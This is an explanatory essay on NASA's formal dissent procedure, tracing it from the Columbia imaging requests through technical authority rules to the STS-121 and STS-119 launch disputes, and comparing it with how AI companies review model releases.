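# Formal dissent procedures in NASA launch decisions and in AI release reviews

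## Why NASA wrote a procedure for dissent, and what a release review is

NASA has a written procedure for people who think one of its decisions is wrong. Anyone working on a programme can ask to have their disagreement recorded and decided by higher management, up to the Administrator, who heads the agency. NASA has called this a "formal dissent" since 2020 and previously called it a "dissenting opinion". The procedure grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Investigators found that engineers had wanted to check the shuttle for damage while it was in orbit, but never got an answer from the managers who could have arranged it.

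AI companies make a similar decision about whether to release a new model. People inside the company first test whether it could do serious harm, and someone then decides whether to go ahead. Staff can disagree with that decision as sharply as engineers disagree about a launch, but it is much less obvious where they can raise their objections.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts on mission STS-107. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and breached the leading edge of the left wing. During re-entry on 1 February, superheated air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminium structure from inside. The shuttle broke up and the crew died. The accident investigators described this physical cause in their executive summary, which the House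 Committee on Science reprinted in *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003). They put as much weight on organisational causes, including barriers that stifled professional differences of opinion.

Film analysts noticed the strike the day after launch. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Decision-making during the flight*, counted three requests for pictures. On 17 January Bob Page, chair of the film analysts' group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, and Hale agreed to look into it. On 21 January Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, called Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson Space Center, because some of White's employees were worried. Austin called a Defense Department office but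 stressed that he was only gathering information. That same afternoon the Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers analysing the strike, agreed unanimously that they needed images. Their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed the request to Paul Shack, who managed the Shuttle Engineering Office at Johnson.

Rocha sent his message to his own engineering managers. Such requests usually went through the Mission Evaluation Room, which supplied engineering support, to the Mission Management Team, the managers in charge of the flight. The Board believed that bypassing this route did harm because programme managers came to see the request as something engineers wanted rather than something necessary for the flight.

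On the morning of 22 January, Hale asked a Defense Department representative to start planning, and the military did. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes. According to the Board's reconstruction, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about the request from Austin and asked four other officials whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said publicly that she had not known the team wanted pictures.

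The team never received a reply to its own request. Late that morning Shack passed on word that the office responsible for the orbiter was not asking for outside help. Engineers took this as a refusal, although it was partly a response to what Hale had started. A contractor manager had told the team's other co-chair, Pam Madera, that only a "mandatory need" would get them images. Most team members shrugged when investigators later asked what that phrase meant. Without pictures, they could not know the damage, so they could not show how badly they needed the pictures.

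Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He told the Board that he did not want to jump the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, from the directorate that ran Mission Control, offered to pursue the matter through her own channels, but Rocha declined because programme managers would still have had to support it. A flight director made enquiries anyway and concluded it was "a dead issue". NASA's highest-ranking safety official, Bryan O'Connor, had also heard about a possible imaging request and left it to the shuttle managers. On 29 January a senior manager at headquarters accepted a Defense Department offer of images, but only at low priority, and nobody took any.

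Each of these people could pass the question along or drop it without breaching a duty. On 24 January a manager summarised the team's analysis orally for the Mission Management Team, without its charts, and the meeting's official minutes omitted the debris strike.

The engineers had concluded that the foam strike did not endanger the flight. They had used a computer model meant for far smaller debris (the foam was some 400 times larger than the test pieces behind the model) and had discounted its more alarming results. Rocha endorsed their conclusion on 26 January, and the next day he and several colleagues confirmed it to a manager. Most of them still wanted the photographs. The disagreement that nobody had to answer was therefore about whether to gather evidence, and a dissent procedure would have had to settle only that. Pictures might not have saved the crew. Managers assumed that nothing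 could be done about serious damage, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), they had not studied the question.

### From recommendation R7.5-1 to formal dissent

The investigators looked for the reasons in how NASA divided money and power. The managers of the shuttle programme controlled its schedule, cost, safety work, technical requirements and waivers (written permissions not to meet a requirement). Safety offices depended largely on funds from the programmes they were checking, so a programme's budget determined how much safety work it could buy. One division chief at Johnson represented the space center, the programme and headquarters at once, and had to give an "independent" assessment of his own activities. NASA already had an anonymous system for reporting safety concerns, but interviewees told the Board that dissenting opinions had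 trouble rising through the hierarchy, which suggests that a reporting system alone is not enough.

After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a commission had already urged NASA to set up independent safety oversight. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the agency still did not have it. The Board looked to the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, for a model that worked. There, the people responsible for technical requirements are not responsible for cost and schedule. Leaders insist on hearing minority opinions, and when nobody objects to a proposal, they expect management to examine it critically itself.

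Recommendation R7.5-1 carried the Navy's separation of powers over to the shuttle. The Board told NASA to establish an independent Technical Engineering Authority with responsibility for technical requirements and all waivers to them. Among other things this authority was to:

- set the technical standards and be the only body that could waive them
- run the systems for analysing failures and reporting hazards
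- decide which events count as anomalies
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready for launch

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, because managers in the Columbia case had drifted towards treating the foam strike as one more familiar event. The recommendation would have created a second centre of power in the programme, but it did not include a procedure for dissent, so NASA had to work out for itself how an individual engineer would take a concern to the authority.

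NASA's *Organizational Structure*, a chapter of the agency's internal review known as the Diaz report, treated the lack of authority and independence in safety and engineering as a problem across the agency, not just in the shuttle programme. The first remedy was a system of "warrant holders". The Administrator made the Chief Engineer the agency's technical authority, and the Chief Engineer delegated parts of that authority to individuals by name rather than by post. Each major system had its own warrant holders. On the shuttle, for example, one person might hold the warrant for the orbiter and another for propulsion. The holders were to be independent of the programme's managers and its funding.

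*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a set of training slides from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), describes how the agency replaced this arrangement with one closer to Goddard's existing practice, in which engineering and safety staff report through their own chains, parallel to project management. By 2007 there were three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical.

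In March 2007 NASA wrote all this into its rulebook for space flight programmes, NASA Procedural Requirements (NPR) 7120.5D. According to NASA's *NPR 7120.5D High Level Overview* (2007), one purpose of the rewrite was to formalise technical authority, the granting of waivers and the resolution of dissenting opinions. If the parties cannot agree, they jointly take the matter to successively higher levels of management. An engineer who invokes the procedure therefore no longer depends on a manager's willingness to pass the question up, a safeguard that was missing in January 2003.

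NASA renamed the process thirteen years later, partly because of a review of technical authority that began in 2017–2018. In September 2018, a NASA council approved a plan to carry out the review's recommendations (NASA, *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan*, 2018). A small team from the three technical authorities' offices then proposed changes to the dissent process, and in a memo of 18 June 2020 NASA (2020) announced that "Dissenting Opinion" would become "Formal Dissent". The older term was easy to misread because people on engineering projects hold dissenting opinions every day. Hyde and colleagues now use lower-case "dissenting opinion" for those ordinary arguments, which a project should settle by talking, and "formal dissent" for a substantive disagreement that its author wants higher management to decide.

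NASA's outside safety panel still worries about the independence of the technical authorities and stressed the need to protect that independence as private companies take over more of the work in space (*NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026).

### Two lines of authority and the flight readiness review

Programmatic authority is the line of managers who answer for a programme's cost, schedule and success. Technical authority is a separate line that also runs down from the Administrator. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the two are kept separate in practice because the engineering official on a project is not paid from the project's budget, and managers in the space center's engineering organisation sign that official's performance appraisal. The official also sits on the project's decision boards. The project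 pays most of the engineers who design and analyse the hardware, so they cannot hold technical authority, but they can take a problem to someone who does.

The programme manager remains responsible for the outcome, and on most questions the technical official can only advise. But a project needs a waiver from the technical authority if it wants to fall short of a requirement that the technical authorities own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency requires every pressure tank to withstand twice its working pressure, and a cautious project decides on two and a half times. The project may later drop its own extra margin without a waiver. To go down to one and a half times, it needs a waiver, and a refusal binds the manager. The manager can then accept the refusal, withdraw the request or file a dissent, so the procedure is for managers as well as engineers.

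A waiver of this kind needs concurrence, the recorded agreement of a required official that a risk is acceptable. An official who withholds that agreement is said to non-concur. Only people in certain posts can give or withhold concurrence, but any member of the team may dissent. In 2002 a task force had suggested making concurrence work like a lock on shuttle launches, with three "keys" to the certificate of flight readiness, one held by an independent safety office. The Board considered this solution imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch.

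Before a mission, all this comes together at the flight readiness review, where responsible officials state whether their part of the mission is ready and go through problems left over from earlier flights. How much the review achieves depends on what people bring to it, as the foam shows. On STS-112, two flights before Columbia's last flight, STS-107, foam from the same part of the tank dented the cover of an electronics box on a booster. At the review for the next mission, STS-113, the tank's managers argued that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue. Other officials objected to that wording and insisted on "accepted risk", and the shuttle flew. Nobody raised the matter at the review for STS-107.

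During Columbia's flight, Ham reread the argument from STS-113 and told her superior that it "was lousy then and still is", but by then it had become the precedent. The Board pointed out that people who called the foam dangerous would have been contradicting the programme's most rigorous review, in which many of them had taken part.

### What an AI company reviews before a release

An AI developer's counterpart to the launch decision is the release review, in which the company decides whether a model may go into use. Release can mean letting the company's own staff use the model, offering it to a few selected customers, opening it to the public through a website or a paid connection, or publishing its weights (the numbers that training has produced and that make the model work) for anyone to download. Publishing weights is about as final as a launch, because the company cannot recall copies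 that other people have made. It can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot undo harm already done.

Large developers commonly judge a release against a frontier safety framework, a document in which a company publishes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A typical concern is biological weapons. Testers examine how much a model would help someone trying to make one, and a worrying result obliges the company, under its own rules, to add protections such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security around the model's weights. The framework plays roughly the part of NASA's technical requirements. Both NASA and the companies wrote their own rules, so it is more useful to compare who may waive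 a rule and who pays that person.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model, usually at release, describing the tests, their results and the safeguards in place. It is often outsiders' main evidence of what happened in the review. The company writes it for publication and presents its own conclusions in it, so it is not equivalent to minutes of a meeting where people agreed or disagreed.

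### Dissent, noncompliance report and public warning letter

Someone who thinks an organisation is about to do something dangerous can respond in several ways, which people often confuse. One is to dissent, which means objecting to a permitted decision and asking someone with more authority to weigh the reasons and decide. Suppose a bus company's managers decide to run the older tyres for one more winter, which they are entitled to do because the tread is above the legal minimum. A mechanic who thinks this is a mistake can dissent by putting the reasons in writing and asking the director to rule on it.

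Now suppose the mechanic measures a tyre on a bus in service and finds the tread below the legal minimum. Telling the company's compliance officer or the transport regulator is a noncompliance report, which is a report that the organisation has broken the law or its own rules. Whoever handles it has to establish the facts and compare them with the rule, but doesn't need to decide whose judgement is better.

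In a public warning letter, current or former staff state a safety concern to the public or to government. At the bus company, drivers and mechanics might write to the local newspaper that the buses are unsafe in winter. Their letter may be about a poor judgement, a broken rule or the general state of the garage. It can put pressure on the company that an internal memo would not, but its readers have no duty to reply and usually no power to make the company fix the buses.

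Columbia's flight gave employees grounds for both a dissent and a noncompliance report. The shuttle programme required the Mission Management Team to meet every day during a mission, but the team met on five days out of sixteen. An employee could have reported that as a breach and proved it from the meeting dates. The engineers knew they could point to no such requirement for the photographs. Rocha's unsent e-mail was a dissent, and a channel for reporting broken rules would not have got him an answer.

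## How a formal dissent is filed and resolved at NASA

The current rules on dissent take up about two pages across two documents. NPR 7120.5F is the rulebook for space flight programmes, which NASA (2024) last reissued as an interim directive. NPD 1000.0C is the agency's governance handbook, in which NASA (2020) defines a formal dissent and lists the steps for handling one. Training material from 2007, when the procedure was new, explains why NASA wanted each step and what a dissent cannot do.

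### Telling a dissent from a preference

A team member taking a position on a decision has three choices: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. Most disagreements at work call for the second choice. For example, an engineer may argue for another supplier, lose, and then help make the chosen one work. Anyone who keeps quiet is in effect making the second choice too, whatever they privately think, because only a formal dissent obliges a manager to act.

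NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, called a dissenting opinion "a big deal" and gave three conditions for that third choice. The disagreement must rest on a sound rationale, the person must think it important enough for higher management to review and decide, and the person must specifically ask for the procedure. Remarks such as "I can live with it" or "the other alternative is better" do not qualify.

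The handbook's current definition is similar and requires the individual to think the decision is against NASA's best interest. Besides safety, the rulebook mentions programmatic, medical, acquisition and accounting issues, so a budget analyst who thinks a cost estimate is far too low can use the same procedure as an engineer worried about a fuel tank.

The dissenter judges whether the issue is important enough. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, written for the same edition of the rulebook as the slides, calls this the individual's "personal decision", so a manager cannot reject a dissent as trivial. It is less clear who judges whether the dissenter's reasons are sound. The handbook requires a clear rationale and rules out "vague or unyielding opposition", but it does not assign anyone to check the rationale before the dissent goes forward. A manager who finds the reasons weak can argue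 that in writing, but the procedure does not let the manager reject the dissent.

The rulebook and the handbook cover NASA's headquarters and field centers, but they apply to contractors and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory only as far as the relevant contracts or agreements provide. Some of the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing worked for contractors. An engineer in their position today would need to know whether the employer's contract includes these rules.

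### The request and the joint memo

The formal dissent procedure starts when a person tells the decision maker that they want their disagreement recorded and resolved as a formal dissent. Without this request, even weeks of objections don't start the procedure. The request distinguishes the dissent from the other objections a manager hears, so nobody can later claim to have mistaken it for a routine complaint. Rocha's unsent e-mail about Columbia would have qualified if he had added this request and sent it to the decision maker.

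NASA expected people to raise concerns during the discussions leading up to a decision, so that the decision maker could take them into account. According to the FAQ, dissenters should also know the procedure and be competent in the matter they are disputing.

Next, both sides write a memo together. It contains:

- the issue in dispute
- the facts that both sides accept
- each side's position, with its reasons and the consequences it expects
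- each side's recommendation

A representative of each view approves the memo, the other affected parties agree to it, and it then goes to the next level of management. The dissenter therefore has a say in the words that higher managers read, which the engineers in the Columbia case never had.

Writing down the agreed facts can also narrow a dispute. Two people arguing over whether a part is "safe" may find that they accept the same test results and disagree about a single assumption. According to the FAQ, other programmes that used written memos found that writing made disputes less personal and in many cases settled them before they reached a higher level. NASA gave no figures for this, but the benefit is plausible, and a memo that doesn't settle the dispute still saves the decision-maker time.

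The joint memo has an obvious weakness, because a manager who is slow to comment on a draft can hold the dissent back. The rules set no deadline in days and call only for teams to raise unresolved issues "quickly" and for higher management to give a "timely" review. A dissenter who faces deliberate delay can appeal, because the right of appeal covers dissatisfaction with the process as well as with the outcome.

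### The decision and the appeal

The next level of management considers the memo, and the level above that receives notice of the dissent. If a dispute starts within a project, for example, the project's managers try to settle it and the programme's managers hear about it. NASA explained in 2007 that the notice lets the more senior managers get involved if they want to and prepares them to act quickly if the dispute reaches them. The notice also makes a dissent harder to suppress, because the person handling it knows that their own superior has heard of it.

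If two people in the programmatic line disagree, the dispute goes up that line. If an official with technical authority disagrees with a project manager, the dispute goes up both lines together, and at each level the manager and the corresponding technical official try to agree. In engineering and safety disputes, the two lines meet at the Associate Administrator, who supervises the heads of NASA's mission directorates, the headquarters divisions that each manage a group of programmes. Medical authority comes directly from the Administrator, so a medical dispute may have to reach the Administrator before one person can settle it.

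Management puts its decision in writing and sends it to the dissenter and to the managers who had been notified of the dissent. The decision also becomes part of the programme or project record.

The handbook also requires an official who overrules a lower-level authority, or who does not accept a dissent that is going to appeal, to explain why to the person who raised the issue and to the officials further up the chain. Informing those officials helps the dissenter because whoever hears the appeal can see the reasoning they are asked to uphold. However, NASA does not require the official to answer each of the dissenter's points or to put the explanation in writing.

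A dissenter who is still dissatisfied may appeal to each higher level in turn, up to the Administrator, whose decision is final. According to the FAQ, the original manager must support the dissenter's right to continue and help take the issue to the next level.

### When there is no time for a memo

In urgent cases the two sides may present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards. They must cover the same points as in a memo, include representatives of every affected organisation, and notify the second level of management in advance. This shortens the paperwork, but the dispute still goes up through the same levels of management, which could be too slow if a launch is hours away.

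In 2020, NASA renamed its formal dissent process and added a faster way to escalate a dissent, according to the rulebook's summary of changes. A Center Director, who runs one of NASA's field centers, may request an expedited hearing at any level, including before the Administrator, after judging that a quick resolution is in the interests of both the agency and the dissenter.

A dissenter who wants an expedited hearing has to persuade the Center Director to request one. Center Directors are reasonably well placed to listen, because they are responsible for technical authority at their centers and do not normally make a programme's cost and schedule decisions. But they also answer for the work that programmes assign to their centers, so they are not entirely independent.

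### What the technical authorities do for a dissenter

The rulebook makes working-level engineers responsible for raising issues with the project manager, their center's engineering management or the project's chief engineer. The chief engineer, who holds technical authority on the project, can raise the issue on the project's boards, alert the engineering chain outside the project and file a formal dissent in their own name. If the levels below cannot resolve a dispute, NASA's Chief Engineer hears appeals on engineering matters and the Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance hears those on safety. An engineer who wins a technical authority's support therefore has an official of matching rank on their side at the next meeting.

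A technical authority who thinks the manager is right has no duty to argue the engineer's case, and the engineer must then pursue the dissent alone. The technical authority is also not wholly independent of the manager. The project does not pay the chief engineer, but NASA has the project manager concur in the chief engineer's appointment. This may help them work together, but it gives the manager some influence over who checks the project's work.

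A dissenter also needs to know in what capacity the official is speaking. The 2007 slides distinguish between a technical authority who shares experience as a board member and one who exercises technical authority. NASA told projects they could treat the former as advice. An engineer who hears the chief engineer agree with them in a meeting may think the chief engineer has taken up their dissent, when the manager has only noted another opinion.

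The rulebook and the handbook use the same sentence to forbid retribution, requiring teams to foster and respect diverse views "with no suppression or retribution". NASA's policy on safety and mission success (NASA, 2022) also calls for people to be able to report concerns and alternate opinions without fear of reprisal. The dissent rules do not specify where to complain about retaliation, who would investigate it or what would happen to a manager who retaliated, so a dissenter has to look for a remedy elsewhere.

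Some retaliation would be hard to prove. For example, a manager might not ask for the same engineer on the next project. Technical authorities are better protected against this than most dissenters, because the programme neither pays nor appraises them.

### A dissent does not stop the work

According to the 2007 slides, a project can go ahead when a technical authority has dissented, and the current rulebook keeps this rule. The two sides should resolve the dissent before the project acts "whenever possible". But the manager may proceed at risk, meaning while the dissent is still being considered, if the manager thinks this is in the project's best interest. The next level of both the programmatic and the technical line must then be told.

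According to the slides, these higher officials would have to judge the dissent and should be told before the project went ahead. The current rule requires that they be told of the decision but does not specify that this must happen before the project proceeds.

Proceeding at risk is reasonable when the project can undo the step. If a manager orders parts during a dispute and the dissenter wins, the agency has wasted money. A launch cannot be undone, even if the dissenter wins later. The same rule covers both cases, so the dissenter has to get a decision before launch.

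The responsible technical authorities must concur before a programme can accept a remaining risk to safety or mission success. If human safety is at stake, the people who will take the risk, or their representatives, must also consent, and the responsible manager must formally accept the risk. The rulebook does not explain how these requirements fit with proceeding at risk. The most natural reading is that a manager may continue with disputed work but cannot treat such a risk as accepted while a required concurrence is missing. That gives an ordinary team member another reason to seek a technical authority's support.

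Separately from the dissent procedure, NASA's safety chief or a delegate could, in an extreme case, suspend any operation or project activity that posed an unacceptable risk to people, property or the mission. The slides quote the organisational directive that provides for this, NPD 1000.3C. NASA added that the dissent procedure did not reduce this power.

The current safety policy, which runs to July 2027, gives similar authority to officials at the field centers. A Center Director or a center's safety director can suspend any activity involving the center's people, facilities or assets if it presents an unacceptable risk. Supervisors may also stop activities they believe expose their staff to an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury, and employees may refuse such work. The policy refers to NPD 1000.3 for the responsibilities of the agency's safety chief and does not restate the power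 quoted in the slides. The current edition of that directive is the place to check whether the safety chief can still stop work.

These powers matter to someone who thinks harm is imminent. Filing a dissent will get them an answer, but they also need to reach an official who can halt the activity while they wait for it.

### Whether these rules are still in force

The expiry dates on both main documents have passed. The interim directive that reissued NPR 7120.5F was due to expire in December 2025, and NASA extended it to 31 January 2026 while a new edition, NPR 7120.5G, awaited approval. In April 2026 NASA listed NPR 7120.5F as running until 3 August 2026. The handbook was listed as expiring on 30 June 2025, but NASA still included it among its directives in May 2026. None of these lists showed a published replacement.

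The documents' dates are old, but a notice in NASA's *NODIS Library*, the agency's online collection of directives, explains why. In July 2026 NASA was reviewing all its directives and had paused updates. It said that previously issued directives remained in effect, so nothing appears to have superseded either document. Anyone about to file should still check the library, since the new edition of the rulebook could change the steps. Searching for both names of the procedure helps, because the handbook still uses "Dissenting Opinion" in a few places.

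### A dissent over a valve test

In this invented case, a team is building an uncrewed lunar lander. Its propulsion system, one "element" of the project, has a valve that holds back fuel until the engines need it. The valve will open and close about 40 times in flight. In this example, NASA's standard requires a test of 80 cycles, and the project had planned 200. At cycle 70, one of the two test valves began to leak. The leak grew slightly over the next ten cycles but stayed within the permitted limit. The element manager ended the test at cycle 80, which saved five weeks.

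The manager has broken no rule and needs no waiver, because the other 120 cycles were the project's own extra margin. A test engineer called Ruiz thinks the seal is wearing out, while the manager thinks it is settling into place. At a review meeting Ruiz asks to have her disagreement recorded and resolved as a formal dissent. The element's chief engineer, who holds technical authority at that level, agrees with her. Their joint memo with the manager reads roughly as follows:

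- Issue: whether to fly this type of valve after 80 test cycles instead of the planned 200.
- Agreed facts: The valve needs about 40 cycles in flight. Both test valves completed 80. One began to leak at cycle 70, and the leak grew until the test ended but stayed within the limit. Completing the test would take five weeks.
- Ruiz's position: A growing leak suggests wear, and nobody knows how fast it would grow after cycle 80. Checks on the ground will use up some of the flight valve's life before launch. A serious leak in flight could prevent the landing.
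- The manager's position: The valves have lasted twice as long as they need to. Small leaks are common while a seal settles. A five-week delay would use up all the spare time in the schedule.
- Recommendations: Ruiz wants the test completed before anyone installs the flight valve. The manager wants to install it now.

Ruiz and the chief engineer sign the memo for one side, and the element manager signs for the other. The heads of the test laboratory and the lander assembly team sign as affected parties because the outcome will change their schedules. The memo then goes up through the levels on NASA's 2007 chart.

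| Level | Who considers the dissent | Who receives notice | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Project manager and project chief engineer | Programme manager and programme chief engineer | They disagree. The project manager has the flight valve installed at risk and informs the programme level. |
| Programme | Programme manager and programme chief engineer | Head of the mission directorate and NASA's Chief Engineer | They also disagree, so the dispute goes to headquarters. |
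| Headquarters | Head of the mission directorate and NASA's Chief Engineer | Associate Administrator and Administrator | They agree that 80 cycles are enough and explain why. Ruiz appeals. |
| Associate Administrator | Associate Administrator | Administrator | The Associate Administrator upholds the decision. Ruiz appeals again. |
| Administrator | Administrator | Nobody higher | The Administrator orders a test of a spare valve to 200 cycles before launch, while assembly continues. |

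At each level, the officials sign a written decision, which goes to Ruiz, to the managers who were notified, and into the project's record. Until the dispute reaches headquarters, the two lines of authority disagree, so it would move up even if Ruiz didn't push it. Once the Chief Engineer at headquarters sides with the head of the mission directorate, the dispute continues only because Ruiz has a personal right of appeal.

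The project manager also does not know yet whether the gamble will save time. If the spare valve fails at cycle 120, the project may have to remove the flight valve from a partly assembled lander, which could delay it by far more than the five weeks the manager hoped to save.

Few disputes about a valve test would reach the Administrator, and the memo alone might have settled this one. The element manager could have offered to test a spare once both sides had written that they did not know what would happen after cycle 80. If the leak had been found two days before launch, Ruiz and the manager would have presented the same points orally, and a Center Director could have asked the Administrator to hear them immediately.

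### A checklist for dissent procedures

| Feature | NASA's version |
|---|---|
| Who may file | Any team member, with contractors covered as far as their contracts provide |
| Joint statement | Both sides set out the agreed facts, their positions, their reasons and their recommendations |
| Higher decider | The next level of management, with notice to the level above it |
| Reasons | An official who overrules must explain the decision to the dissenter and to higher officials |
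| Appeal | Level by level, up to the Administrator |
| Record | The written decision goes into the programme's or project's record |
| Protection | A ban on suppression and retribution, with no enforcement steps in the dissent rules |
| Independent help | Separately funded technical authorities, who may take up a dissent but do not have to |

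## What happened when NASA engineers dissented

In June 2006, three years after the loss of Columbia, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the space shuttle Discovery. The Administrator listened to them for two days and decided to launch. NASA wrote the dissent procedure into its spaceflight rulebook nine months later, but the two officials already had a right of appeal. They left an unusually clear record of why they did not use it.

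### Two votes against STS-121

Discovery's mission, STS-121, was the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. On the first, in July 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound broke off a long ramp that shielded pipes on the side of the external tank. NASA removed that type of ramp. Engineers were then most worried about the ice-frost ramps, lumps of foam around the 37 metal brackets that held the pipes in place. The foam kept ice from forming on the brackets before launch, but it could crack and come off in flight.

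Spaceflight Now reported that NASA tried a new ramp design, but a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old design shed only a little foam. According to SpaceNews, engineers were divided over what to do until the Administrator, Michael Griffin, announced in April 2006 that Discovery would fly with the old ramps. Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the safety chief, disagreed. In 2003, O'Connor had left the question of photographing Columbia's wing to the shuttle managers.

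A safety panel at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center also objected, and *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (Bergin, 2006) quotes its findings. The tank's builder, Lockheed Martin, had been comparing foam losses with a limit of 0.08 pounds (36 grams). The panel objected that this limit was based on what the manufacturing process usually produced, not on what a shuttle could survive. It believed the safe limit was more than ten times smaller, perhaps 0.004 pounds, so a tank could meet its requirements and still destroy the shuttle. Marshall's engineers thought the ramps could shed pieces of more than 0.2 pounds.

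NASA gave the ramps its worst risk rating, "probable/catastrophic". Harwood (2006) explained in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that this meant engineers thought the foam would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. No shuttle had ever flown with a part in that category. Wayne Hale, who had tried to get pictures of Columbia and now managed the shuttle programme, considered the risk too high for a programme manager to accept alone. He referred the decision to the agency's leaders and recommended that they accept the risk for a few flights.

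The flight readiness review ended on 17 June. Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, polled the board, and everyone was "go" except O'Connor and Scolese. The members then had to sign a certificate printed with the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission". Both men crossed out those words and wrote their own, which Harwood published in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (2006). Scolese wrote that he remained "no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" but would not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. O'Connor was also "no go" but wrote that he would not appeal Griffin's acceptance of the risk and would "concur with proceeding with mission".

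Reporters found this baffling. The two officials thought foam could damage Discovery too badly for it to return to Earth. But the shuttle would still reach orbit, where the astronauts could inspect the damage and, if necessary, wait on the station for a rescue. The station could support them for about 82 days, and NASA expected to be able to launch the shuttle Atlantis by 21 August. In *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery*, O'Connor and Scolese (2006) said that NASA should redesign the ramps before the flight but that the crew could return safely. O'Connor acknowledged that the plan had a weakness, since Atlantis would have the same ramps.

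Griffin explained his decision at a press conference straight after the review, transcribed in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). He thought the risk rating was wrong. The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had not caused either of its two losses. The computer models predicted more foam loss than engineers had seen in flight, so he doubted that anyone understood the problem well enough to design a better ramp. He expected a flight to provide data. He also worried about the schedule. The shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and waiting would push more of the station's assembly flights into the final years, when pressure to launch might be greater. He accepted that losing another shuttle would probably end the programme.

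Part of this disagreement was about how many flights to consider. Suppose "probable" meant an even chance of catastrophe over 100 equally risky flights. The chance over the remaining 16 or so flights would then be about 10%, so Griffin could reasonably say that a catastrophe was unlikely. But his argument from the shuttle's record would be weak, because at the same odds the shuttle had a 45% chance of completing 114 flights without one. Even if both the engineers' rating and Griffin's view of the remaining flights were right, they would still have to decide whether a 10% risk was acceptable.

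A dissent at a review would normally lead to another review at a higher level, but O'Connor told reporters that he did not appeal because Griffin had attended this one and had formally accepted the risk the day before everyone signed. "He was the appeal level," O'Connor said. He had voted no to make sure that someone senior enough made the decision, and Griffin did. Having Griffin at the review saved time, but it also meant that any appeal would have gone to the person who had chosen the old ramps in April.

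Griffin told reporters that the safety and engineering offices' input was "advice". If NASA flew only when everyone agreed, he argued, it would not need an Administrator. That is a fair argument against giving every senior official a veto. But Griffin's approach also left the technical authorities with less power than the Columbia investigators had wanted, since they could force the Administrator to decide but could not stop the launch.

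Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and returned safely on 17 July. One safe flight is almost no evidence of who was right, because at the odds in the example more than 99 flights in 100 would end safely. NASA's handling of the objections is easier to assess. During Columbia's flight, the official minutes of a management meeting left out the foam strike. In 2006 two officials wrote their objections on the launch certificate, and Administrator Griffin defended his decision in public the same day. However, both men held top jobs and were, in Griffin's words, "long and valued friends" of his, so a junior engineer could not judge from their experience what to expect.

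### The valve that delayed STS-119

In 2009, objections did stop a launch. When the shuttle Endeavour launched in November 2008, flight controllers noticed too much hydrogen flowing through one of the three valves that keep the fuel tank at the right pressure. A fragment had broken off the valve's poppet, the tapered plug that regulates the flow. On another flight, a fragment might puncture the pipe behind the valve. Discovery, which had the same kind of valve, was due to launch on mission STS-119 on 19 February 2009.

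*Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), an article for a NASA magazine, describes the three flight readiness reviews that followed. At the first, on 3 February, the head of engineering at Johnson Space Center said his people did not understand the flow around the valve and so could not say how likely another break was. NASA delayed the launch and ordered more tests.

The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours. The shuttle programme recommended flying. *STS-119* (Bergin, 2009) reports that several participants had come intending to record their dissent because they considered the test results bad or inconclusive. During the meeting, an engineer learned by phone that a test had used particles softer than a real fragment, and told the room that the good results therefore meant less than everyone had thought. Gerstenmaier, the chair, talked about how a delay would affect the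 schedule. A few people took this as pressure to approve the flight, while others thought he was giving them useful context. He then gave the groups 40 minutes to confer and polled them. Engineering, safety and some of the center directors said no, and NASA removed the launch from its schedule.

Engineers used the delay to find the missing evidence. Until then, they could see small cracks in a poppet only by polishing it, which made it unfit to fly. An engineer at Marshall showed that an eddy-current probe, which detects flaws by how they disturb electric currents in metal, could find cracks without polishing. His colleagues also found that small cracks grew slowly, so a valve that passed inspection should last at least one flight. The third review approved the launch on 6 March. Discovery lifted off on 15 March, after an unrelated leak caused a further delay, and completed its mission safely.

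Neither account mentions a formal dissent. The engineers and safety officials got the decision they wanted at the poll, and they would have needed the dissent procedure only if Gerstenmaier had overruled them. Kohut and Cohen told the story as a success for NASA, but Bergin, writing for an independent website, also reported that the programme had wanted to fly.

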